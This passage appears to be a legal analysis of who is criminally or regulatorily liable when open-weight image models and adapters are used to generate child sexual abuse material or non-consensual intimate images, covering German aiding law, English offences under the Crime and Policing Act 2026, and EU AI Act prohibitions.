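Two computer scientists wrote a template scenario with a user, a model and the person legally responsible for the model. It covers the model's development, publication and download, the user's request, the generation of the image and what happens to the image afterwards. They also listed the properties that could vary, such as the model's purpose, the terms of use and the quality of the content moderation. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the scenarios separately. The computer scientists compared the answers, and the whole group then discussed the differences until it agreed.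 Separate analysis is a sensible check on the habits of each profession, but the paper presents only the agreed view, though it acknowledges that the first answers differed. A publisher would benefit from knowing where they differed, because a court might well hesitate at the same points.

In the baseline scenario, a publisher releases a general-purpose base model for download. The publisher used state-of-the-art moderation during training but has no contact with the model after release, and the terms of use do not mention CSAM. A user in Germany downloads the model and deliberately generates CSAM with it. In the group's view, the user is the principal because they started the generation and intended the result, and the publisher may be an accessory because it provided access to the model. Negligence is not enough to convict either of them.

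#### How conditional intent works

Intent has a wide meaning in German law, so the rule about negligence protects publishers less than it may seem to. Intent includes conditional intent, which means recognising that a result may follow and accepting it, even while hoping that it will not. Somebody who recognises the same possibility but seriously trusts that nothing will happen is only negligent. Two people could therefore publish identical files and only one of them commit a crime, because of a difference in attitude that neither has written down.

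Prosecutors therefore have to infer the attitude from circumstances, such as the developer's technical expertise. A developer who knows how people use image generators will find it hard to claim that they expected nobody to misuse theirs. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues add that a model's stated purpose can be evidence. A stated purpose of generating furniture for a catalogue or people for advertisements makes no difference to the analysis, but a mention of nudity may help to prove intent. Publishing an adapter for generating CSAM leaves no doubt about intent.

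#### Why a ban in the terms of use can count against the publisher

The study concludes that a clause forbidding CSAM does not shield developers, though many would expect it to help, and that it may even be used as evidence that they foresaw the risk and accepted it. The clause is good evidence of foresight, since nobody bans something they have never thought of. It is weaker evidence of acceptance, because a person who forbids an act has at least said that they do not want it.

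The same reasoning could apply to a safeguard, because a filter for CSAM also shows that its developer had thought about CSAM. Yet the study treats good safeguards as a strong point in the publisher's favour. These conclusions are consistent if foreseeing a crime and accepting it are separate questions. The clause and the filter both show foresight, but the filter makes the crime less likely, while the clause alone has very little effect. A publisher who identified the danger and then relied on a licence clause appears to have accepted the danger. Deleting the clause would not help the publisher much, because the publisher's expertise could prove foresight anyway.

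#### Why the moment of download matters

According to the study, a publisher is unlikely to be aiding an offence if state-of-the-art moderation reduces the risk of misuse to a level that criminal law still tolerates. If moderation is absent or out of date, the publisher may have consciously accepted the risk. Moderation improves over time, so a court has to choose which date's standards to apply.

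Mojica-Hanke and colleagues choose the moment when the user gains technical access to the model. For a hosted service, that moment recurs with every request, because the operator could have updated the system in the meantime. For a model that the user runs offline, it is the download. Suppose a developer publishes a file in January with the best safeguards then available. Someone who downloads it in February gets a model with current protection. If the usual standard has risen by December, a new download of the same file may count against the developer, who has done nothing since January. But safeguards invented after a user's download cannot make the developer an accessory to what that user does with the file.

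This is awkward for researchers, who often deposit models in long-term archives that do not allow later changes. The authors recommend policies that would let an archive remove a model in such cases. It is also awkward for publishers whose models other sites have copied, because people may download those copies long after the publisher has withdrawn the original.

#### Services, borders and the limits of the study

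A company that hosts its own model can see more of how it is used and therefore has more obligations. *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*, a University of Passau study, opens with the example of Grok, a hosted system. An operator is not automatically liable for storing a user's CSAM, but must act promptly after learning of it. An operator who knowingly sells user histories that contain CSAM could be a principal in distributing it. The study treats the user as the person who generates the image even on a hosted service, which is the opposite of the result in Yuyao.

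German law allows prosecutors to pursue CSAM offences even when the act took place abroad and no German took part, so a developer who publishes a model from abroad may still be prosecuted. If someone other than the original developer has modified the model, liability falls mainly on whoever modified it last.

These are the views of a small group of lawyers on a question that no German court had answered, and the authors knew of no criminal case pending against a provider. A conviction would require a prosecutor to treat the release of a model as aiding, and a court to agree. Two of the lawyers are prosecutors, so their reading shows that a prosecutor could take this view.

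### English law on helping and encouraging

English law requires a more definite state of mind. An accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know the facts that make it criminal. The Supreme Court confirmed in *R v Jogee* (2016) that foreseeing a crime is evidence of that intention but does not replace it. A supplier need not want the crime to happen. The court gave the example of an arms supplier who intentionally helps a customer even though it is uncertain what the customer will do.

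The *Serious Crime Act 2007* creates three offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which a person can commit even if nobody goes on to commit the crime itself. Under section 44, a person must do something capable of encouraging or assisting an offence and must intend to encourage or assist it. A person does not have this intention "merely because such encouragement or assistance was a foreseeable consequence" of the act, and the *Serious Crime Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* make the same point. An English publisher who foresaw and accepted misuse would therefore not commit the section 44 offence on that basis, though a German one might be guilty of aiding.

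Section 45 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* requires a person to believe that the offence will be committed and that their act will encourage or assist it, but not to intend to help. Section 46 covers someone who believes that one or more of several offences will be committed but does not know which. In both cases, the prosecution must also address the other person's state of mind, which Part 2 of the Act allows it to do by proving that the accused was reckless about whether that person would act with the fault the crime requires.

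The word "will" is difficult to apply to a file that anyone can download. If a publisher expects one downloader in 10,000 to make an unlawful image, and 100,000 people download the model independently, the probability that at least one of them will make such an image is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000, or about 99.995 per cent. The publisher is then almost certain that somebody will commit the offence, while believing that any particular downloader is very unlikely to do so.

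Section 45 does not make clear which of these beliefs counts. If a belief about users as a whole were enough, the publisher of any popular image model would be at risk, as would the manufacturer of any popular kitchen knife. The Act has a defence for people who can prove that they acted reasonably, and the court must consider how serious the expected offence was and what the accused was trying to achieve. This defence would probably protect the knife manufacturer. A model publisher would have an arguable defence too, but would have to prove it at trial.

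The drafting has not made this easier to predict. In 2011 the Court of Appeal rejected an argument that section 46 was too vague to be compatible with human rights law, as LCCSA's *R v (1) Omar Sadique (2) Zakir Hussain* (2011) records. The Justice Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013) described the offences as "tortuous", a word it took from another Court of Appeal judgment.

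The table assumes that a publisher's model did in fact help somebody to commit an offence.

| What the publisher thought about misuse | Aiding in German law | Section 44 | Section 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It might happen, but the publisher seriously trusted that it would not | No | No | No |
| It might happen, and the publisher accepted that | Possibly | No | No |
| It would happen, though the publisher did not aim to help | Probably | Not for that reason alone | Yes, unless the publisher proves that releasing the model was reasonable |
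| The publisher meant to help | Yes | Yes | Only if the publisher also believed that it would happen |

### Should ordinary business count as helping?

A shopkeeper who sells screwdrivers knows that some customers are burglars. Many lawyers think such neutral conduct should not count as complicity, even when the seller suspects a particular customer. Sellers cannot investigate everyone, the goods are useful to honest people, and the burglar decides to commit the burglary. The same worry about remote suppliers has arisen in American law on aiding and abetting.

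Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted a version of this argument in a 2000 judgment about bank employees who helped customers evade tax by moving money abroad anonymously. If the customer's only aim is to commit a crime and the helper knows it, the helper is an accessory, however routine the service. If the helper merely thinks a crime is possible, routine help is normally lawful, unless the helper recognised a risk so high that helping amounted to taking the side of someone plainly inclined to offend.

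This requires more than ordinary conditional intent, and it could change the result for a publisher with poor safeguards. On Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' reasoning, the lack of moderation may show that the publisher accepted the risk, and acceptance may be enough. Under the rule for neutral conduct, the prosecution would also have to show that the publisher was supporting somebody recognisably inclined to commit the crime. A publisher cannot recognise that inclination in an anonymous downloader. That is either a good reason to acquit or a sign that a rule about bank customers does not work for a file that a hundred thousand strangers can copy.

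A prosecutor might hesitate to accept the second answer if the publisher has read years of reports about the misuse of similar models. A supplier can most easily defend its neutrality when it can do little about misuse without also giving up lawful sales. A shopkeeper cannot sell a screwdriver that works only for lawful purposes, but a developer can filter training data before releasing a model. Whether the release was ordinary conduct therefore depends partly on how much that filtering achieves.

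A supplier also stops being neutral when it adapts the product to the crime. According to 法治日报, the judge in Yuyao said that "technical neutrality" did not protect people who had deliberately altered a model's safety mechanisms. One can agree and still think the company that trained the underlying model was neutral. B falls between these two cases, because the adapter reproduces a real woman without her agreement, but it has many other uses and B had no particular user in mind.

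German courts have considered a similar argument before. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of the German branch of CompuServe, an internet provider, a suspended two-year prison sentence because customers had used the service to reach CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year. German law eventually favoured neutral providers, but Mojica-Hanke and colleagues date legal certainty for them only to 2007, when new legislation was in place.

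### A's position

Under English law, A did not create D's picture. A is also unlikely to be an accessory, because A had never heard of D and had taken steps against this kind of use. Knowing that users can switch off the filter and that people have misused earlier models is foresight, not an intention to help. A section 44 charge would fail for the same reason. The main uncertainty is section 45. If A's staff had written in an internal email that people would certainly use the model to make intimate images of real women, a prosecutor could quote it as proof of belief, and A would need to show that releasing the model was still reasonable.

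German law could make A's managers accessories only if D's private act were a crime there. It would be a crime if the picture had shown a child, and the case would then resemble the study's baseline scenario. The ban in A's licence would be some evidence that A understood the risk of sexual misuse, even though the ban refers to real people in general. The filtered training data and the output filter would be evidence that A had not simply accepted that risk. A court would then compare those measures with the best available on the day D downloaded the model. Replacing or withdrawing the file can improve A's position for future downloads, but not for D's.

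## When is making or supplying a model an offence in the United Kingdom?

A did not create D's picture and probably did not assist D in the legal sense, so a prosecutor would need an offence aimed at the model itself to charge A. English law had no such offence before 2026. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Home Office described offenders who took off-the-shelf models, trained them on large amounts of abuse imagery or on the likeness of one particular child, and sold the resulting models to other offenders. The pictures were illegal, but the Home Office said the models were not. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, had found an anonymous web page with links to tuned models of 128 named victims.

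Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), a law firm's commentary, gives the same reading of the old law. But courts decide what a statute means, not ministries or law firms, and a determined prosecutor could have tried to apply some of the wording of the *Protection of Children Act 1978* to a model.

### Could a weights file already count as an image?

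The law treats stored data as an image if it is "capable of conversion into a photograph". This wording somewhat helps the prosecution, even though a model's weights do not correspond to any one picture. It does not require an original photograph, and the file need not be viewable as it stands. An encrypted picture, for example, cannot be viewed without the right software and a password, but it is still data that somebody can convert. A prosecutor could argue that the same is true of a model, which merely needs different software and a prompt.

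Decrypting a file adds nothing to the picture, because the file already contains everything that makes it a picture of a child. "Conversion" is a strained word for what a generator does, because the prompt supplies much of that content, and the same weights will produce a picture of a bridge if the user asks for one.

Stable Diffusion's weights are also too small to contain its training set. Its 860 million parameters take up about 1.7 gigabytes at two bytes each, and its developers trained it on roughly two billion captioned pictures. That leaves less than one byte per picture, while even a thumbnail needs thousands. The weights may still contain a few pictures that appeared in the training set many times.

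The calculation gives a different result for an adapter. A 50-megabyte adapter trained on 25 photographs has two megabytes for each, which is enough for a decent copy. This does not prove that the adapter stores the photographs, but one trained for too long on too few examples can produce images very close to them. If those examples were CSAM, such an adapter would work rather like a compressed folder, and the wording of the 1978 Act would fit it much better.

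A generator will usually produce the same picture again if given the same weights, prompt, settings and starting noise. If a user keeps all of these, a court might well treat them together as data capable of conversion, because they determine one image. This would affect the user who made the picture, but not A, who published only the weights.

### Two copyright rulings on whether weights contain copies

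Copyright judges have had to answer a similar question, and two courts did so a week apart in November 2025.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that it took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs, which Stability had brought into the country. The High Court in London rejected this argument on 4 November. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible such as a model could be an "article" under copyright law, but she held that a model is not an infringing copy if it does not store or reproduce the photographs and never has.

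On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that licenses music and lyrics. Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to return recognisable lyrics from nine German songs. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and held that this was reproduction, even though the lyrics existed in the weights only as numerical values.

The London and Munich rulings can both be right if a model contains a copy of whatever it has memorised and of nothing else. On the evidence in London, the weights did not store Getty's photographs, while in Munich the output showed that the lyrics were recoverable. In December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to take the point to the Court of Appeal, and the Munich judgment was also open to appeal.

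These answers apply only partly to criminal law, because the 1978 Act, unlike copyright law, does not require the disputed thing to be compared with an original. A model might contain no copy of any photograph and still be able to produce an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child who never existed, so Stability's success over copying would not settle the criminal question in a developer's favour. The Munich reasoning would help a prosecutor only against a model that had memorised CSAM, and probably only if the accused knew or had reason to suspect that it had.

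The consequences also differ. If a court finds that weights infringe copyright, the developer may have to pay for a licence or withdraw the model. If it finds that they are CSAM, everyone who has downloaded them could be prosecuted. Judges are usually reluctant to read a criminal statute that broadly, and the Home Office was probably right about most tuned models. The most likely exception is a model that has memorised abuse images.

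### What section 66I covers

Parliament defined the offence by a model's purpose rather than its contents. A weights file and an adapter are both "information in electronic form", so each is a "thing" under section 66I of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*. A generator is a thing for creating purported intimate images or for "facilitating the creation of" them. The word "facilitating" covers adapters, since an adapter that cannot produce a picture alone can help to produce one.

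But so can the base model, the image software and arguably the computer. Only the words "for use as" exclude them, and whether those words apply depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances. Being able to produce an intimate image cannot be enough by itself, because many capable image models can do that and the reasonable-person test would be redundant.

It is unclear how prominent the purpose must be, because the section contains no word such as "only", "mainly" or "specifically". This makes sense for a photo editor with an undressing button, since the seller should not escape liability just because the other buttons are harmless. The section is harder to apply to a general model, which has no separate feature for depicting bodies. A court would probably look at the supplier's choices: the name, the sample pictures, the training data, the default settings,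 where they advertised the model and what customers paid for. Two developers could upload nearly identical weights and get different verdicts because one of them illustrated the listing with pictures of undressed celebrities.

The section does not mention intention or knowledge. English courts normally presume that a serious offence requires some guilty state of mind, but Parliament can displace that presumption, and the reasonable-person test seems to displace it for the question of purpose. A careless developer might therefore be guilty where a charge under section 44 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* would fail. The offence does not require anyone to download the file or make an image.

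Consent is not part of the offence. In their letter, Hanson and Levitt said that it would capture all intimate image generators, whether people use them for consensual or non-consensual images. A company that makes synthetic nudes only of performers who have agreed to them therefore falls under section 66I unless it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use on people who have not agreed. It is hard to say what those steps are for a file that users can alter. The other defences, in section 66J, cover crime prevention and investigation, the intelligence services and the communications regulator Ofcom. No defence covers art or academic research as such.

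Section 66I uses the definition of an image in section 66E, so the picture must look like a photograph or film of a real adult. Producing pornography of invented adults does not by itself make a model a generator. But if users routinely combine the model with adapters of real people, its developer may have to argue about what a reasonable person would think the model was for.

Training a model before the section came into force on 29 June 2026 was not an offence under it, but a developer who still offers the file for download is offering to supply it. The maximum sentence in the Crown Court is three years, and an offender sentenced to at least twelve months must also register with the police as a sex offender. The Home Office published non-statutory guidance for police forces, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October. The guidance does not bind the courts.

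### What section 46A adds for images of children

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts section 46A into the 2003 Act. The new section also covers possession and has a higher maximum sentence of five years.

Section 46A also covers more kinds of picture than section 66I. Besides indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children, it applies to generators of "prohibited images" under a 2009 statute. YJLC's *AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes these as non-photorealistic images, including cartoons, illustrations and animations. Somebody who tunes a model to draw child abuse in a cartoon style could therefore commit the offence, whereas a generator of cartoons of naked adults is outside section 66I. Scotland's version of the section 46A offence does not cover such drawings of children.

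For possession and supply, the generator must be "made or adapted for use for" creating such images or helping to create them. This refers to the purpose for which somebody made or adapted it, which the possessor need not share. A person who downloads a model knowing that somebody tuned it for CSAM commits the offence even if they never run it. A possessor has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what the model was and had no cause to suspect, or that somebody sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither defence applies to a person charged with making or adapting the generator, presumably because Parliament expected that person to know what it was.

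Section 46A has no defence of "all reasonable steps" and no reasonable-person test. The liability of a general-purpose model's developer therefore depends on how a court reads the word "for". If it means the developer's own purpose, a developer who never wanted the model to produce CSAM is not liable, however poor its filters. If the court judges purpose from outward circumstances, as section 66I requires, a developer who ignored obvious warnings is more likely to be liable. The absence of a reasonable-person test supports the first reading, since Parliament put one into section 66I in the same Act. The presumption that an offence requires a guilty state of mind also supports it.

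Section 46A was still not in force on 25 August 2026. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers generally set the starting date by regulations. For at least part of 2026, therefore, the ban on generators of adult images applied while the more severe offence for images of children did not. During that gap, a seller of models tuned for CSAM could still be prosecuted under the older offences of encouraging or assisting crime, but the prosecutor would have to prove the seller's state of mind.

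| | Section 66I | Section 46A |
|---|---|---|
| **Images** | Realistic intimate images of real adults | Realistic indecent images of children, and prohibited drawings or animations |
| **Conduct** | Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply | The same, and possessing |
| **Test of purpose** | What a reasonable person would consider | Not specified |
| **Main defence** | All reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use | For possession or supply only: no knowledge and no cause to suspect |
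| **Maximum sentence** | Three years | Five years |
| **Where it applies** | England and Wales | England and Wales, with equivalents for Scotland and Northern Ireland |
| **In force** | Since 29 June 2026 | Not by 25 August 2026 |

### Companies, volunteers and borders

Under sections 66L and 46C, a company's directors, managers, secretaries and similar officers are also guilty of its offence if they consented to it or connived at it. Connivance is roughly knowing about the offence and letting it happen. A director who was merely inattentive is not guilty on this basis.

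The same rule covers partnerships and unincorporated associations, which matters for open-weight models because loose groups of volunteers produce many of the derivatives. In an unincorporated association, the rule can make anyone who "exercises functions of management" liable. Lawyers could easily disagree about whether six people who share a chat server are an association, and whether the one who approves the uploads manages it. Each of them could still be liable for what they did personally.

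Section 72 of the 2003 Act already allowed British nationals to be prosecuted in England for certain sexual offences committed abroad. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 66I to that list of offences and extends the rule to companies incorporated, and associations formed, in the United Kingdom. Section 46A has the same extension. A British company therefore could not defend a charge under either section by arguing that its servers were in another country.

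The extension does not apply to an American company, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the company supplied the model in England when somebody there downloaded it. Neither section settles whether such a download counts as supply in England. Even if the argument succeeded, a conviction would have little effect unless the company had staff or property within the court's reach.

Section 66I is law only in England and Wales, and the rule about acts abroad applies only to acts outside the United Kingdom. A British developer who makes an intimate image generator in Paris is therefore covered, but one who makes it in Edinburgh is not, unless enough of the offence takes place in England, such as supplying a customer there.

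### Did Parliament promise not to criminalise developers?

The Home Office factsheet says the CSAM offence "will not criminalise AI developers", in answer to a question about developers whose models offenders misuse. It says the offence targets offenders who optimise models specifically to make them better at creating CSAM.

Some people had expected the Bill to go further. Before ministers introduced it, PoliticsHome's *Crime And Policing Bill Expected To Criminalise AI Models* reported that it could allow the prosecution of companies that made models others used to create CSAM. The idea came partly from Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, who had proposed an offence in 2024 that the previous government did not adopt.

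When the Lords debated the clauses on 2 March 2026, the two sides largely agreed about what the Bill covered but disagreed about what it should cover. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson said that the Bill prohibited models "designed specifically to generate child sexual abuse material" (Hansard, *Report (2nd Day)*, 2026). Kidron complained that the government had narrowed her original proposal to files made "deliberately and exclusively" for that purpose. Lord Russell called such models the tip of the iceberg and said that all the other models were doing the damage.

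Kidron also wanted a duty on general-purpose services. Her amendment 209 would have required the provider of an online service to assess the risk that people would use it to create CSAM. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and fourteen days to agree on a remedy. The statement accompanying the amendment in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* said it was "still possible for general-purpose models to be used" in this way. Hanson replied that the duty would duplicate the *Online Safety Act 2023* and create legal uncertainty. Lord Davies, for the Opposition, asked what standard would apply to a company's assessment of itself. The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121.

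This history helps A. Since *Pepper v Hart* in 1992, English courts have been able to consult a minister's clear statement to Parliament when a statute is ambiguous. Hanson's words "designed specifically" qualify as such a statement if a court finds "for use for" ambiguous. The rejected amendment supports the same reading, but more weakly, because peers can vote against a proposal for many reasons. The factsheet carries much less weight. The Home Office published it on 11 May, twelve days after the Act became law, so no member of Parliament could have relied on it when voting.

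The factsheet is also less precise than the statute. It lists adapting, possessing, supplying and offering to supply, but omits making, which section 46A lists first. Somebody who trained a model from scratch to produce CSAM would be an AI developer in the ordinary sense and would commit the offence. The section also does not require this to be the model's only purpose, although Kidron's summary implied that it did, so a seller could not avoid liability by adding a landscape mode. The assurance is sound if "AI developers" means people who build general-purpose models for other ends, but misleading if it means everybody who trains models.

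More importantly, the assurance concerns only section 46A, and ministers gave none about section 66I. Hanson and Levitt's letter expressly included AI models, and Vaz (2026), a Member of Parliament, told constituents that the amendment "criminalises the developers making and supplying these tools". Both were describing nudification tools, so neither statement shows that a general-purpose model is covered, but they do not give developers a clear exemption either.

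Parliament had little time to consider the point. The government proposed the nudification offence on 23 February 2026, after the Bill had passed through the Commons. MPs were due to consider it on 14 April as one of 532 Lords amendments (House of Commons Library, 2026), and it became law on 29 April.

Hanson's alternative to amendment 209 was a power to bring AI chatbots and similar services under the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Osborne Clarke notes that the final version applies to "AI services", meaning internet services capable of producing AI-generated content. A downloadable weights file is not obviously such a service, since the user's own computer produces the content. Amendment 209 was also about online services, so even if it had passed, a publisher that only releases weights could have argued that the duty did not apply to it.

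### Applying the offences to A, B and D

A made and supplied a "thing", and D used it to create a purported intimate image. Under section 66I, A's liability depends on whether a reasonable person would consider that A supplied it for that use. The filtered training data, the output filter and the licence suggest that A did not, and A did not advertise the model for sexual images. A is therefore unlikely to be guilty and should not need the defence. A is even less likely to be guilty under section 46A, because nothing suggests that A built the model to create CSAM.

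A's legal position could change even if the file did not. "All the circumstances" may include how people actually use a model, and a court would consider the circumstances at the time A supplied it. Suppose researchers found that most downloaders of A's model used it to make intimate images of real women, and A read the study but kept offering the same download. A could still argue that it intended the model for something else, but this would be less convincing because the test in section 66I does not depend on A's intention. Not all known misuse can be enough, or no image model would be lawful. A court would have to decide how much is enough, since the section sets no threshold.

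Section 66I could also apply to D, although the ministers' letter focuses on designers and suppliers. It punishes a person who "makes or adapts" a generator, even if they never supply it to anyone. A user who trains an adapter at home in order to make intimate images of a colleague has made a generator. The maximum sentence for that is three years, compared with six months for creating the image itself. D trained nothing but did combine A's model with B's adapter and run them without the filter, and a prosecutor could call that adapting a thing for use as a generator. This argument seems a stretch if D merely loaded two files, and would be easier to make if D had merged them into a new model.

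B's case is the closest. The adapter is information in electronic form, and it makes it easier to create intimate images of one particular woman. B used clothed photographs, mentioned nothing sexual and uploaded the file to a site whose rules forbid sexual depictions of real people. On the other side, the woman is not famous. Adapters of a footballer or an actor have obvious uses for fans, but a reasonable person may wonder why strangers would want to generate pictures of somebody they have never heard of. The sample images, the tags and B's other uploads could easily decide the case. (C, as host, has a separate exemption if it did not know what it was storing and removes it promptly once it does.)

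If the court did decide that B had supplied a generator, the defence would be unlikely to succeed. B would have to prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use, and there is no sign that they took any, such as keeping the file private.

Suppose that the photographs showed a fifteen-year-old girl. Section 66I would not cover an adapter made to depict her, because it concerns images of adults. Once section 46A is in force, the prosecution would have to show that B made the adapter for creating CSAM, probably by proving B's own purpose. An upload with no sexual content would be harder to prosecute than the same upload depicting an adult, although the maximum sentence is higher for the offence involving a child. It would also be harder to convict anyone for possessing the adapter, since that offence depends on what somebody made or adapted it for. A downloader who tuned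 it for abuse images would have the required purpose and commit the offence of adapting it.

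## What does the European Union's ban ask of those who release models?

The European Union has also begun to prohibit the tools that generate these images, but through product regulation rather than a new crime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the AI practices that the Union bans outright. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. A provider that breaks them risks a large fine and an order to withdraw the product. The prohibitions can cover a general-purpose product even if its maker never wanted it to produce such images. The regulation specifies the conditions for this, whereas the English offences leave them largely to the courts.

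### What the two prohibitions cover

Point (ba) prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies unless the person has consented, and the consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Section 66E is more lenient, because a reasonable belief in consent is enough to avoid conviction.

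Point (bb) prohibits the same three acts for systems that generate CSAM, as the EU's 2011 directive defines it. Consent is irrelevant, but an exception applies where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person was entitled to do what they did. Recital 13's examples are criminal investigations and red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before a regulation's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them.) Point (ba) has no such exception, so a tester checking whether a system generates intimate images of adults would be wise to use the likenesses of people who have consented.

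Recital 12 explains what "realistic" means. The person's face, voice or body must look or sound credible, but the scene need not, so the ban covers a believable nude of a real woman standing on the moon. It does not cover cartoons, images of nobody identifiable, or pictures that reveal no intimate parts. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reports that public interest in the subject revived when fake pictures of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie circulated. Because such pictures reveal no intimate parts, a system that could produce nothing more explicit would be lawful under Article 5.

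Paragraph 1b adds that editing an existing intimate image is not "manipulation" if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the sexual activity. Someone can therefore offer a tool that brightens such an image or replaces its background. Paragraph 1b applies only to point (ba), so it does not cover tools that retouch CSAM.

### Two ways a provider can break the ban

The AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Paragraph 1a(a) makes the provider liable in two situations.

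In the first, the system's intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material. The Act determines purpose from what the provider wrote in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation, so a website that promises to undress anyone in a photograph clearly qualifies. A company whose product makes intimate images only of people who agree can operate lawfully, but under recital 12 it should collect consent reliably and be able to demonstrate it.

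A general-purpose image generator is more likely to fall into the second situation. Here a regulator has to establish several things:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the prohibited material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
- A user can obtain it "without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that somebody observes or reports.

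"Reproducible" presumably excludes a one-off result, but the regulation does not say how often an attempt must succeed. It also does not define a significant technical modification. Writing a clever prompt does not modify the system at all. Switching off a filter that comes as separate software changes the system, but hardly significantly if it takes a moment and no skill. Retraining the model on thousands of new pictures is surely a significant modification.

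A ready-made adapter is harder to classify, because loading one takes little effort but alters the weights in use. A developer has to answer for what its model does with popular third-party adapters if "significant" refers to the user's effort, but mostly does not if it refers to the size of the technical change. The second reading fits the paragraph better, because the first condition concerns the system's own design and training. But a developer that built its product around loading adapters, and promoted it that way, could not rely on this argument so easily.

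### How good must the safeguards be?

The article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material. Recital 12 is more forgiving and treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of generating it. Suppose safeguards cut the share of successful attempts from 60 per cent to 5 per cent. The provider could call that a sufficient reduction, but a regulator could reply that a user who made twenty independent attempts would still have about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once. Because the operative article uses the stricter words, a provider should not assume that the recital will protect it.

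The word "demonstrably" also matters in practice, because a provider can hardly demonstrate a reduction it never measured. A small developer with good filters but no test results may be worse off than a large one with slightly weaker filters and a thorough report.

Recital 12 lists many possible measures, including data cleaning, refusal training (teaching a model to decline certain requests), content filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection and a way for people to report problems. Several of these work only while the provider runs the system. The assessment must also consider foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification, so a filter that anyone can turn off counts for less than its performance in the developer's own tests would suggest.

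The recital mentions open-source releases once, in a sentence about correction. When people get round the safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system's "release and distribution strategy". A publisher of downloadable weights cannot recall existing copies but can replace the file it offers and warn the sites that host copies. The recital's wording on prevention does not include the same allowance. Arguably, a publisher who knows that later correction will be weak should do more before release.

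### Is a downloadable model an AI system?

All of this applies to AI systems, but a weights file may be only a model. Recital 97 of the original AI Act says that models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own, because they need further components, such as a user interface. If A had published only a weights file, it could argue that it had placed a model on the market and that Article 5 did not apply.

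The wording of the European Union's 2026 regulation gives this argument some support. The new prohibitions refer only to systems, whereas Article 4a, which the regulation also inserted, refers to providers of "AI systems and models". This suggests that lawmakers named models separately when they wanted to include them. Since the penalties are severe, a court may hesitate to add a word that lawmakers left out.

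The narrow reading is the better one for a bare file of weights, although parts of the text point the other way. Paragraph 1a refers to a system's training and architecture, and recital 12 to data cleaning and open-source releases, which are largely features of models. The reference to open-source releases would look odd if no publisher of weights could ever break the ban. It would still have a meaning, because people also release complete systems under open-source licences, with the weights, the software and an interface in one package. The narrow reading will protect fewer publishers than one might expect, since many want people to try their model and provide something to run it with.

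| What somebody releases | Is it an AI system? | Who is the system's provider? |
|---|---|---|
| A weights file with a description | Probably not | Nobody yet |
| An adapter | Probably not, as it does nothing alone | Nobody yet |
| Weights with sample code that generates an image | Open to dispute | The publisher, if this is a system |
| Weights packaged with an installer and an interface | Yes | The publisher |
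| A website that runs somebody else's weights | Yes | The website's operator |
| An interface without weights, which a user combines with a downloaded model | Only once combined | Unclear |

Suppose a company, E, downloads A's model, adds a page for uploading photographs and sells the result as a nudify service. E has developed a system and offers it under its own name, so E is the system's provider, and the system's intended purpose breaks the ban. A supplied a component of that system. Whether E has also become the provider of a new model depends on how far it modified the weights.

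The last row of the table describes a gap. The maker of the interface can say that its program generates nothing without a model, and the model's publisher can say that a model is not a system. The user completes the system by combining the two at home. Under the AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so on a very literal reading the user is the provider. But a provider acts under its own name or trademark, which describes a business much better than a private individual.

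If weights count only as a model, the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models may still apply, but they contain no equivalent ban. Marie Seck and Magdalena Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation, examined those rules in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (2026). They found that even providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", can choose whether to include NCII and CSAM among the risks they assess.

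Some people who want a stricter law also seem to doubt that the ban covers open weights. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, which found 50 of them, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. It recommends that the EU's rules "should also cover" the misuse of open-weight models.

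### Why an open-source licence does not help

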